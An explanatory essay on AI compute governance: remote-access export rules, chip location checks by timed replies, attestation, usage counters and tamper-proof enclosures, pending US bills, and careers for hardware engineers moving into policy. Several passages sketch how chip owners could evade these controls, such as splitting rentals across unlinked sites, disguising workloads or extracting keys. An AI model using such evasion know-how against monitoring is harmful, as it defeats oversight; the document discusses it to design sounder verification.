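A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet instead of importing one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to stop this. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that they know will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have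 90 days to get a licence.

The rule counts computing power as significant when the chips' combined TPP exceeds 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary. That is about

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s,

or roughly 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At the speed assumed above, 760 chips would need more than ten years for the example training run, so the threshold is far below frontier scale. They could still train smaller models or serve a good one to many users.

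The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work as a unified whole, so someone has to decide which connections count. A company could apparently stay under the limit by renting 700 H200s from each of five unconnected data centres. It could serve users from all five but would struggle to train one large model across them, because the chips have to exchange results throughout training. Engineers keep finding ways to train with less communication between chips, so the right definition of a link will change.

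The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for each user. Traditional recommenders look up scattered entries in huge tables and do little arithmetic on each, while language models mostly multiply large matrices. A kernel engineer could probably tell the two apart from a chip's activity. But newer recommenders are built more like language models, and a customer might try to make a language model look like a recommender to get the exemption.

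Hardware knowledge matters at the foundry too. The rule leaves foundries and packaging firms fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer isn't meant for AI data centres. An experienced physical designer can often tell a lot about a chip's purpose from its layout. The bureau is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method for adding up linked sites as key issues for the industry to comment on.

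### Forecasting chip supply and performance

Governments also want to know how many AI chips the world can make next year, how fast they will be, and how many China can get. Company announcements are a poor guide because a chip needs several scarce parts at once.

Suppose foundries can supply 20,000 wafers a month, each with enough good dies for 21 large chips, which is enough for 420,000 chips. If each chip needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory and memory makers can supply 2.4 million stacks a month, manufacturers can finish only 300,000 chips. A forecast based on wafers alone would be 40% too high. A hardware expert would also ask whether designers could use six stacks per chip, which would raise the limit to 400,000 chips with less memory each.

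Forecasts also help estimate how quickly a new rule would take effect. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year, and from 2028 every new chip has a feature for checking its location. Chips without the feature would provide half of all computing power after one year and an eighth after three. If chips improve faster than expected, the old ones would provide a smaller share, but any fixed threshold in the rule would also go out of date sooner.

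### Where is the chip?

The simplest way to track chips is a registry that gives each one a number and records its owners from the factory until someone destroys it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such proposals, compares this to the way inspectors account for nuclear material. Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. If 5% of the chips in a large data centre are missing, a random sample of 60 has a

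1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

chance of including at least one of them.

Visits are slow and expensive, so lawmakers are also interested in checking locations over the internet. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way on average, so the chip is no more than

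5 × 200 = 1,000 km

from the server. With a server in Singapore, that rules out mainland China, which is about 2,000 km away at its nearest point.

The chip is usually much closer than the limit suggests, because detours and processing add to the delay. Suppose the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, 300 km from the server in Singapore. The cable follows an indirect route of 450 km, so the signal takes 4.5 milliseconds to travel there and back. Routers add 2 milliseconds and the chip takes another 2 to prepare its reply. The total delay of 8.5 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 850 km of the server.

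Delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so the server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply. A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, since it could come from Shanghai or from a nearby chip on a congested network. A cautious inspector would also allow for radio links, which carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away, which still rules out mainland China.

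The method works badly near borders. Seoul is about 400 km from the Chinese coast, so a server there could rule out China only if the chip replied within 4 milliseconds, and in the example the routers and the chip alone add that much delay. A second server can narrow the area. If two servers are 1,600 km apart and each places the chip within 1,000 km of itself, the chip must be in the overlap between the two circles, which is 400 km wide and 1,200 km long.

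Even a rough location would help investigators. One person interviewed by Reuters said it would separate chips that are very likely not smuggled from those that need investigating. Suppose a company has exported 100,000 chips and smugglers have taken 5,000. If 95% of the legitimate chips reply quickly enough, investigators are left with 4,750 legitimate chips and 5,000 smuggled ones, about a tenth of the original number.

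However, a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia that passes every location check, so tracking and the remote access rule are both necessary.

### How a chip proves its identity

Timing a chip's reply is useful only if no other chip can send it. The manufacturer therefore gives each chip a private key, a secret number that should never leave the chip. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that a reply came from that chip.

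An example with small numbers shows how this works. The private key is 7 and the public key is 3, and both sides divide their results by 33 and keep the remainder. The server sends the number 4. The chip calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16, and sends back 16. The server calculates 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4, the number it sent. Only a chip that has the private key can reliably produce the right answer. With numbers this small anyone could work out the private key, but real keys are far too long for that.

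The server picks a new random number each time, so an attacker can't record an answer and reuse it later. For attestation, the chip signs a short fingerprint of its firmware together with the random number. The server compares this fingerprint with those of approved versions. Changing a single line of the firmware would produce a different fingerprint.

This works only while the chip's private key stays secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls extraction of the key the main security issue, because other chips could then impersonate the original. A smuggler could move a chip to China while another device in Singapore uses its key to respond to checks. The proof also covers only the software the chip measured. It doesn't reveal who is using the chip or show that the approved firmware is free of bugs.

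### Checking how chips are used

Suppose two governments agree that neither will allow a training run above 10²⁶ operations. Each needs evidence about the other's data centres, but neither wants to show a rival its companies' models. A hardware expert has to find measurements that would reveal a forbidden run without revealing much else, and that the data centre's owner couldn't easily fake.

Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, its memory accesses, the data on its links to other chips, and its power use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the research organisation RAND has suggested designers could adapt these counters and add logic to enforce limits set by a licence.

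Counting operations isn't enough, though, because the 29,000 chips in the example would do just as many in 100 days of answering users' questions. Inspectors would have to combine the total with other clues, such as how the chips communicate. But an owner could add useless traffic to make one kind of work look like another. Designing this monitoring requires people who know how large training runs use hardware, and others who are good at thinking of ways to cheat.

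Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how AI models are trained. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training, and the company would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors could then take fingerprints from a few chips, rerun the corresponding parts of the training, and see whether the results matched. Shavit and two colleagues later tested ways of checking such records on small language models. Frontier training runs are harder to check, partly because the same calculation can give slightly different answers on different chips.

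A more ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that would sit beside the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and monitor the instructions and data going in and out. It could confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, or that a model had passed a certain test, without revealing the model. It could also block work that broke an agreed set of rules.

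FlexHEG is an example of a hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature built into a chip or server that helps verify or enforce a rule about its use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that an add-on device that checks a chip's location would take one or two years to develop, and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. If work began in January 2027, the devices would be in place in 2029 at the earliest. The AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human AI researchers before then. Before the devices could be fitted, inspectors would have to find the existing chips, relying on owners' reports, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

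### Making the features hard to remove

Security engineers usually protect a chip's owner from outsiders, but in chip governance the owner may be the attacker, and may have a laboratory, a large budget and thousands of chips to practise on. The engineers have to estimate what kind of attacker a security feature could withstand, and for how long.

Some designs only leave evidence of tampering for an inspector to find. Others detect an intrusion and erase the chip's keys, which works without an inspector but makes false alarms expensive. If rough handling in transit sets off the alarm on 1 in 1,000 chips, the example data centre loses 29 chips, worth $870,000 in total. The enclosure also has to let out a kilowatt or so of heat and let thousands of electrical connections through, so packaging engineers need to be involved from the start.

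A skilled team should try to defeat any device claimed to be tamper-proof before anyone accepts the claim. Engineers who have debugged faulty chips in a lab would be good at this because they know how to work out from the outside what a chip is doing.

### What exists in late 2026

The technology for checking location is the closest to widespread use. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly tracks its own TPUs in a similar way to protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers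 in smuggling crackdown*. In both cases the owner wants the tracking to work, whereas a smuggler would switch it off or try to fake the chips' location.

| Mechanism | Status | Main thing missing |
|---|---|---|
| Signed proof of a chip's identity and firmware | In products, including Nvidia's H100 | Strong protection against a hostile owner |
| Counters for operations, memory use and power | In products | Reports that an outsider can trust |
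| Location monitoring by the owner | In products | A way to make unwilling owners take part |
| Timed replies to an independent server | Possible with existing chips and new software | A network of trusted servers, and a law |
| Checks of training records | Prototypes on small models | Tests on frontier training runs |
| Chips that start only with a valid licence | Mostly on paper | Secure design and an agreed licensing body |
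| Guarantee processor in a tamper-proof enclosure | Mostly on paper | A tested device that factories can mass-produce |

### The Chip Security Act and related bills

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for exported AI chips. The first version, introduced in May 2025, would have required location checks within 180 days. The government would then have studied stronger features, such as protection against tampering, and could have required them within two years (CSIS, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*).

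A House committee passed a weaker version in March 2026. Its text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), allows a year and requires only techniques that are already feasible. The Department of Commerce could choose timed replies or settle for periodic audits. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them. This seems right, because the random sample of 60 chips works only if the operator has no time to borrow replacements for the missing ones.

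On 8 December the House published an annual defence bill that includes new tracking requirements for businesses (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The bill was not yet law, but the House could vote on it that week. Its prospects were good, since Congress had passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

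The same package includes two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months and give Congress a say over exports of advanced chips. The MATCH Act would press American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act but it would still stop exports of several critical tools that China can now buy. He also said the legislation would make the Department of Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips, which would give part of November's rule a firmer legal basis.

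If the package passes, officials will need engineers' advice to decide which tracking methods are good enough. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, plans a stricter bill in 2027 that may create more work. Newsroom America reports that the bill would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and that the system would check the licence before the chip could connect.

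### Objections and replies

Chipmakers have disagreed publicly about whether tracking can work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this. Foster's account is second-hand and he wants the bill to pass, but Fleet Intelligence makes it believable. The association may still be right that nobody has tested tracking on a large scale against owners trying to cheat.

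Nvidia's main public objection is that a hidden way to disable a chip is a security weakness that hackers could also use. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that the company's chips have no backdoors or kill switches and shouldn't have them. This is a serious argument against remote shutdown, because an attacker who got hold of the signing key could disable chips in hospitals and banks as well as smuggled ones. The argument is much weaker against timed replies, which mostly use security features the chips already have and don't let anyone switch a chip off. Foster's proposed licences are closer to what Reber warned about, and Reuters reported that they would be harder to build than location checks.

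Privacy matters more as the monitoring gets more detailed. A timed reply reveals little more than a data centre's rough location, which is rarely secret. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Chip Security Act, adds that companies, not the government, would have to prove where their chips are, and that audits could cover sites with no internet connection. Counters are more intrusive because they could show a rival when a company is training a new model and how large the model is. FlexHEG's designers want the chip to report only an agreed fact, such as whether a training run exceeded the limit. That would solve much of the problem if it works, but both sides would have to trust the device.

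A system for controlling chips could also give too much power to whoever runs it. 80,000 Hours warns that restricting access to computing power could concentrate power or raise tensions between countries. A government that can decide which chips run could target political opponents or allies as well as smugglers. Designers could prevent any one country from acting alone by requiring signatures from, say, three of five countries to change the rules on a chip, although any three could still act against the other two. Location checks carry less of this risk because they only provide information, which is a good reason to start with them.

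Companies also worry about lost sales. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies lobbied the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill. Foreign customers may not want American chips that report their location. Chinese officials summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, which the company denied. While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell most of the chips these customers turn down to other buyers, so the immediate loss is small. The larger danger for the company is that customers get used to Huawei's chips and write software for them. Supporters reply that better tracking could make exports easier, since officials may be more willing to approve a sale if they can check where the chips go. The original bill allowed for this by letting the government recommend changes to export rules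 based on how well exporters complied.

The hardest objection to answer is that AI developers keep learning to do more with fewer chips. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given model by two-thirds every year. The run that needs 29,000 chips today would need about 1,070 in three years, not many more than the 760 or so that the remote access rule allows. A developer could buy or smuggle 1,070 chips much more easily than 29,000.

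Chip controls may still keep a rival behind the frontier, because companies with more chips can use the better algorithms too. The controls are much less useful for preventing a particular dangerous ability from spreading, because the number of chips needed to develop it keeps falling. They mostly delay that spread, and part of the forecasters' work is estimating for how long.

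## What governance jobs exist for hardware experts, and whom do they suit?

The best-known argument for moving from AI hardware into governance is Erich Grunewald's 2023 career review for 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers with social impact. Think tanks, start-ups and university groups now hire for the kind of work he described, but there are few jobs and most pay much less than chip companies do. The jobs suit engineers who already know chips well and like explaining them. Someone who would have to learn about chips first has weaker reasons to choose this path.

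### What the 2023 review recommended

Grunewald argued that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival and that computing power is one of AI's main inputs. People who understand chips can therefore help forecast how quickly AI will improve and help governments control how companies develop it. He thought people who already had this expertise should consider governance work one of their best career options.

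He didn't recommend the path to most people. It takes strong maths and science skills, and the most useful knowledge comes only from years of studying or working with hardware. He was unsure whether people with no background in the subject should focus on it at all, unless it especially excited them.

Grunewald estimated that in mid-2023 the equivalent of 3 to 12 full-time people worked on forecasting AI progress with a focus on hardware, and 10 to 20 on other compute governance work. He asked around, counted the people he knew of, and raised the upper figures to allow for others. He included only people who wanted to reduce existential risk, so an export-control official with other motives wouldn't count.

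He left open whether the field needed many more experts or only a few. Researchers told him the need was strong, but they were less sure it would last five years. He also pointed out that the field had no experts on certain parts of AI hardware, so even one person who knew about one of those parts could be very valuable. For example, a group with five chip architects would probably learn more from its first packaging engineer than from a sixth architect.

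Grunewald wrote the review as a contractor while working at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that employs such experts, according to IAPS's *How Expertise in AI hardware Can Help with AI Governance*. He disclosed the connection. His job there means he knew the field well but also had a reason to want more people in it.

### How big the field is now

There seems to be no newer count that uses Grunewald's definition. The whole AI safety field grew from roughly 400 staff in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. If compute governance has grown at the same rate since mid-2023, his count of 13 to 32 people would now be about 40 to 100.

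That range is only a guess, but other evidence also suggests a small field. By April 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had gathered about 40 people in Berkeley for a workshop on ways to verify international agreements on AI. The participants found essentially no community working on treaty verification in mainland China. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the field as "still tiny" and short of both talent and money, and Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026) refers to "a small group of engineers".

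Interest in hardware governance is growing faster than the field. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Philanthropists have started paying for some of this work. In 2025, Longview Philanthropy planned to give out $2 million to $10 million, according to its *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for 8 to 40 years of one engineer's work, with nothing left for equipment.

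So a shortage of experts doesn't guarantee a job for everyone who qualifies. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* says there are far more open roles than qualified people, but it covers every kind of technical policy work and gives no figures for hardware.

### Who hires, and for what

The most familiar governance jobs are at think tanks. IAPS's *Researchers / Senior Researchers* (2025) advertised for people to study chip smuggling, China's efforts to make its own AI chips, and data-centre security. They would write policy memos, answer officials' questions and meet people in government and industry. IAPS wanted at least one year of relevant experience for researchers and five for senior researchers, and counted chip design as relevant. Grunewald also lists RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, both of which have published research on AI chips.

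Other research organisations want more specialised knowledge. Epoch, which studies trends in AI, has advertised for a computing hardware specialist to investigate what computing power costs and how developers split work across many chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's advertisement for a *Technical Governance Researcher* requires no degree, but lists knowledge of AI chips and how they are made among its preferred backgrounds.

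Start-ups have jobs closer to ordinary engineering. Lucid Computing has advertised for a hardware engineer to build attestation software, analyse GPU kernels and work with chipmakers on security, according to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*. The company also runs racks of Nvidia H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack. The team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures.

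Amodo, an engineering company in Sheffield, is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The system copies the traffic on the rack's cables and reruns some of the work to check whether the owner has described that work truthfully. In July 2026 the company advertised a wide range of verification roles in Sheffield and London, without stating a salary (Amodo Design's *AI Verification*).

FPGA engineers could join this work with little retraining. Participants at the Berkeley workshop discussed whether the devices that copy traffic should use programmable network cards, which are easier to experiment with, or custom FPGAs, which are more secure. Cankaya also wants analogue designers, formal verification researchers and people who build hardware for high-frequency trading.

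Universities design similar devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published by an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, describes a gateway that would record a fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a group of AI chips. A demonstration would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. For example, four engineers for four months, at the same $250,000 a year each, would cost about $330,000.

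Governments have been slower to hire. In 2023 Grunewald wasn't sure that they were ready to employ chip experts directly. 80,000 Hours now expects many new hardware-focused regulatory jobs in the next few years, and names the Bureau of Industry and Security as an important employer. The bureau's November rule on remote access makes such jobs more likely, because it also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Somebody has to assess the applications, but the bureau could give that work to its existing staff, and new rules don't automatically come with money for new posts.

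Some US government jobs are open only to citizens, and intelligence work requires a security clearance. Engineers who don't want a permanent government job may eventually be able to help in emergencies. LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) proposes that agencies prepare to bring in outside experts quickly during an AI crisis, and lists hardware engineering among the eight kinds of expertise they might need.

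AI safety institutes mostly test models, so they have less to offer a chip designer. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, the head of Amodo, writing as tomsmilton, urges Britain's AI Security Institute to join existing verification projects and then start its own, but admits that Amodo would benefit.

AI developers and chipmakers employ far more hardware experts than all these organisations combined, but few of those experts work on governance. OpenAI advertises for verification engineers, but they would test its next AI chips rather than verify treaties. Nvidia's staff who deal with export rules do work closer to governance, and the company announced an expansion of its export control and national security programmes on 30 November 2026 (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Engineers in such a programme could learn things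 about chip sales that no think tank can see. However, Nvidia lobbies against new chip controls, so they might end up helping to weaken a rule they support.

### What the jobs pay

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, offers one-year visiting posts (*Research Scholar* (2026)) and more senior ones in which fellows lead their own research (*Research Fellow*). The table also includes IAPS's *International Strategy Research Role OR Research Manager*, a 2026 vacancy outside its compute policy team. For comparison, the last row is from an AI chip start-up in Texas (OLIX's *Digital Design Verification Engineer* (2026)).

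| Job | Year | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS researcher, compute policy | 2025 | $60,000–$110,000 |
| IAPS senior researcher, compute policy | 2025 | $111,000–$220,000 |
| IAPS senior researcher, international strategy | 2026 | $111,000–$130,000 |
| GovAI research scholar | 2026 | £75,000–£103,500 |
| GovAI research fellow | 2026 | $134,500–$170,000 |
| Epoch computing hardware specialist | Undated | $150,000–$180,000 |
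| OLIX verification engineer | 2026 | $170,000–$285,000, plus shares |

A verification engineer who leaves a mid-range OLIX salary of about $228,000 for a GovAI research fellowship at $152,000 would lose $76,000 a year before tax, or $380,000 over five years, as well as any shares. An engineer who moves from the bottom of the OLIX range to the top of the GovAI range would lose no salary. 80,000 Hours warns that the gap widens with seniority, and that jobs dependent on government funding or short contracts are less secure.

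The pay gap may be much smaller outside the United States. IAPS can hire in most countries, and GovAI's pay for a visiting scholar would compare well with many British engineering salaries.

### How people have moved across

Bill Foster, the congressman who wants chips to check for a licence, spent more than 20 years at Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, where his work included designing chips for particle detectors. He won a seat in Congress in 2008. That experience helps explain why he could judge what Nvidia's representatives told him about location checks. Few engineers will get elected, but members of Congress also need staff who can judge technical claims like these.

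Lennart Heim, one of the best-known researchers in compute governance, studied computer engineering, specialised in the field at GovAI and then led research on computing power at RAND. His career suggests that an engineering degree can be enough to start with, if the person keeps learning about chips on the job.

Other people go into government for a few years. Jake Taylor, a quantum physicist at a government laboratory, joined the White House science office in 2017 and helped shape a 2018 law that authorised about $1.2 billion for quantum research. He didn't work on AI chips, but a chip architect could take a similar temporary post.

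These three succeeded, but nobody keeps a list of the engineers who tried to move and couldn't. Fellowships are a more ordinary way in. In 2025, 74 people did three-month full-time fellowships at GovAI, and people from its programmes went on to the US Senate, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. GovAI's one-year post allows technical research, and past scholars have used it for government secondments (GovAI's *Research Scholar*). Most of these people probably weren't hardware engineers. Engineers with years of experience may not need a fellowship, since Grunewald writes that some can move directly into senior research or policy jobs.

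### Advising from an industry job

An engineer can also help without leaving industry. For example, a researcher proposing a tamper-proof enclosure might assume that the chip inside needs only 300 watts of cooling. A packaging engineer could spot the mistake in minutes and explain how a realistic figure would change the design. Otherwise, the researcher might spend weeks on something that no factory could build. Giving this kind of help for four hours a month takes about one working week a year.

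Advisers usually can't share what they know about their employer's unreleased chips, and they should ask the company before commenting on rules that affect it. They should also tell the researcher about their conflict of interest. An Nvidia engineer may be right that a threshold is unworkable, but the researcher would want a second opinion. Questions about published designs, general manufacturing limits or ways to cheat a proposed test are easier to answer.

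IAPS's 2025 vacancy was open to people who could work at least 20 hours a week, with pay in proportion to their hours. An engineer whose employer allowed part-time work could try policy research this way, though a chip company might object if the research concerned its own products.

### Industry first, policy now, or staying put

The main reason to work in industry first is to gain experience that is hard to get any other way. A graduate who spends five years at a chip company might see one or two designs through to tape-out and will know which parts of a proposal are difficult. Saving $40,000 a year over those five years would also cover a $76,000 pay cut for more than two and a half years.

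However, people's plans change. They buy houses, have children and get used to a high salary, or simply come to love designing chips. If there is a 15% chance each year that someone gives up on switching, the chance that they still intend to after five years is

0.85⁵ ≈ 44%.

They would then have to be about 2.3 times as useful after the switch to make up for that risk alone. Five years of experience could easily make that much difference in deep technical work, such as trying to break a secure enclosure, but probably not in writing memos about export rules. Grunewald suggests that people who worry about getting stuck save more than usual, donate everything they earn above a fixed amount, and stay in a community that shares their values. Setting a date to apply for governance jobs would also help.

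An engineer who moves into policy now avoids this risk and could work on the tracking rules that Congress is considering. If AI can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, five years of preparation would be far too long. 80,000 Hours says many roles need less technical expertise than people assume, and even a bachelor's degree in computer science is often highly valued in Washington.

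This can be true even if Grunewald is right that the most useful expertise takes years to acquire, because an official who has to explain a performance threshold needs a different level of knowledge from an engineer who has to design a chip around it. The field can use many people with the official's level of knowledge, as long as they know someone with the engineer's to call. Hardware knowledge also goes out of date quickly for policy researchers who never work in industry.

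Staying in industry makes the most sense for people who would dislike policy work or can't afford the pay cut. They keep learning about the newest chips, but their jobs may do nothing for governance unless they work on security or advise researchers. They can donate instead. If an engineer at a verification start-up costs $250,000 a year, donating $50,000 a year would cover a fifth of that. But the field is short of people as well as money, so an engineer who would be good at governance work can probably contribute more by doing it than by donating.

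Experienced engineers have the best reasons to switch to governance now, because they already have the expertise that is slow to acquire. New graduates who want to build security devices are usually better off getting some industry experience first, preferably in hardware security or FPGAs, while those more interested in policy can apply for fellowships straight away. A hardware degree makes sense only for students who would be happy with an ordinary hardware career, because nobody knows how many governance jobs there will be when they graduate.

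### Does working on better chips do harm?

Someone who goes into industry because they worry about AI will spend several years helping to make AI cheaper and more powerful. Grunewald's review lists this as one way the plan could do more harm than good.

One reply is that a single engineer makes very little difference. Suppose 300 people take two years to design a chip. If one more engineer shortens the project by a three-hundredth, the chip arrives 2.4 days earlier. If the company would otherwise have hired someone 90% as good, it arrives about six hours earlier than it would have with that person.

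This reply works well for a junior verification engineer but badly for a leading architect. If an architect's idea makes a chip 2% faster and the company sells a million of them, that equals 20,000 extra chips, more than two-thirds of the number in the previous section's example training run. Chip companies also say that experienced designers are very hard to replace. If they are right, the engineers with the most to offer governance also speed up AI the most while they stay in industry.

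Some people think faster chips are good on balance, because they also make medical research and AI safety work cheaper. Others argue that holding back chips while algorithms keep improving would only cause a more sudden jump in AI capabilities once better chips arrived. Both arguments could be right, but neither has much evidence behind it, and people who already want to build faster chips have a reason to find them convincing.

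Amodo prefers to speed up technologies that improve safety, an approach it calls differential technology development. An engineer at a chip company can do the same by working on attestation or secure boot instead of a faster matrix unit. The distinction isn't perfect, since better security also helps to sell chips, but it is a sensible way to choose between two job offers.

A few years of junior work seem easy to justify if they lead to useful governance work, but decades of designing faster chips are much harder to justify that way. Engineers who leave industry for governance could still do harm. Grunewald warns that bad actors could exploit the systems that governments build to monitor computing power.

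### How to find out whether it suits you

Many engineers would dislike policy research because they would spend more time writing and talking than building, and a good analysis might change nothing for years. Several experts told 80,000 Hours that one of the most useful skills is acting as a bridge between technical and policy people. IAPS wants staff who give numerical estimates even when they are unsure, and who are honest about how unsure they are. That can be uncomfortable for someone used to running more simulations until the answer is clear.

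For a first test, which takes a weekend, an engineer could write two pages for a legislator's assistant on one technical question from the November remote access rule, such as when two data centres count as linked. A friend with no technical background should then be able to explain the argument back. If the result is good, the engineer can submit it to the Bureau of Industry and Security before comments close in January. Publishing it might also help later, since 80,000 Hours says one widely read analysis can quickly establish someone as a credible voice.

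Applying for a job can also take little time. IAPS told applicants in 2025 to spend no more than two hours on the first set of questions, and those who got further did a written task that resembled the work. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety careers, runs a selective course on governing frontier AI that takes six full days, or longer part-time. Someone still interested in governance work after that could ask their employer for three months' leave to do a fellowship.

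Engineers who would rather build something can try using an FPGA board to copy the traffic between two computers, then ask a friend to try to sneak data past it. Anyone who enjoys that but dislikes writing the two pages would do better to apply to Lucid or Amodo before a think tank.
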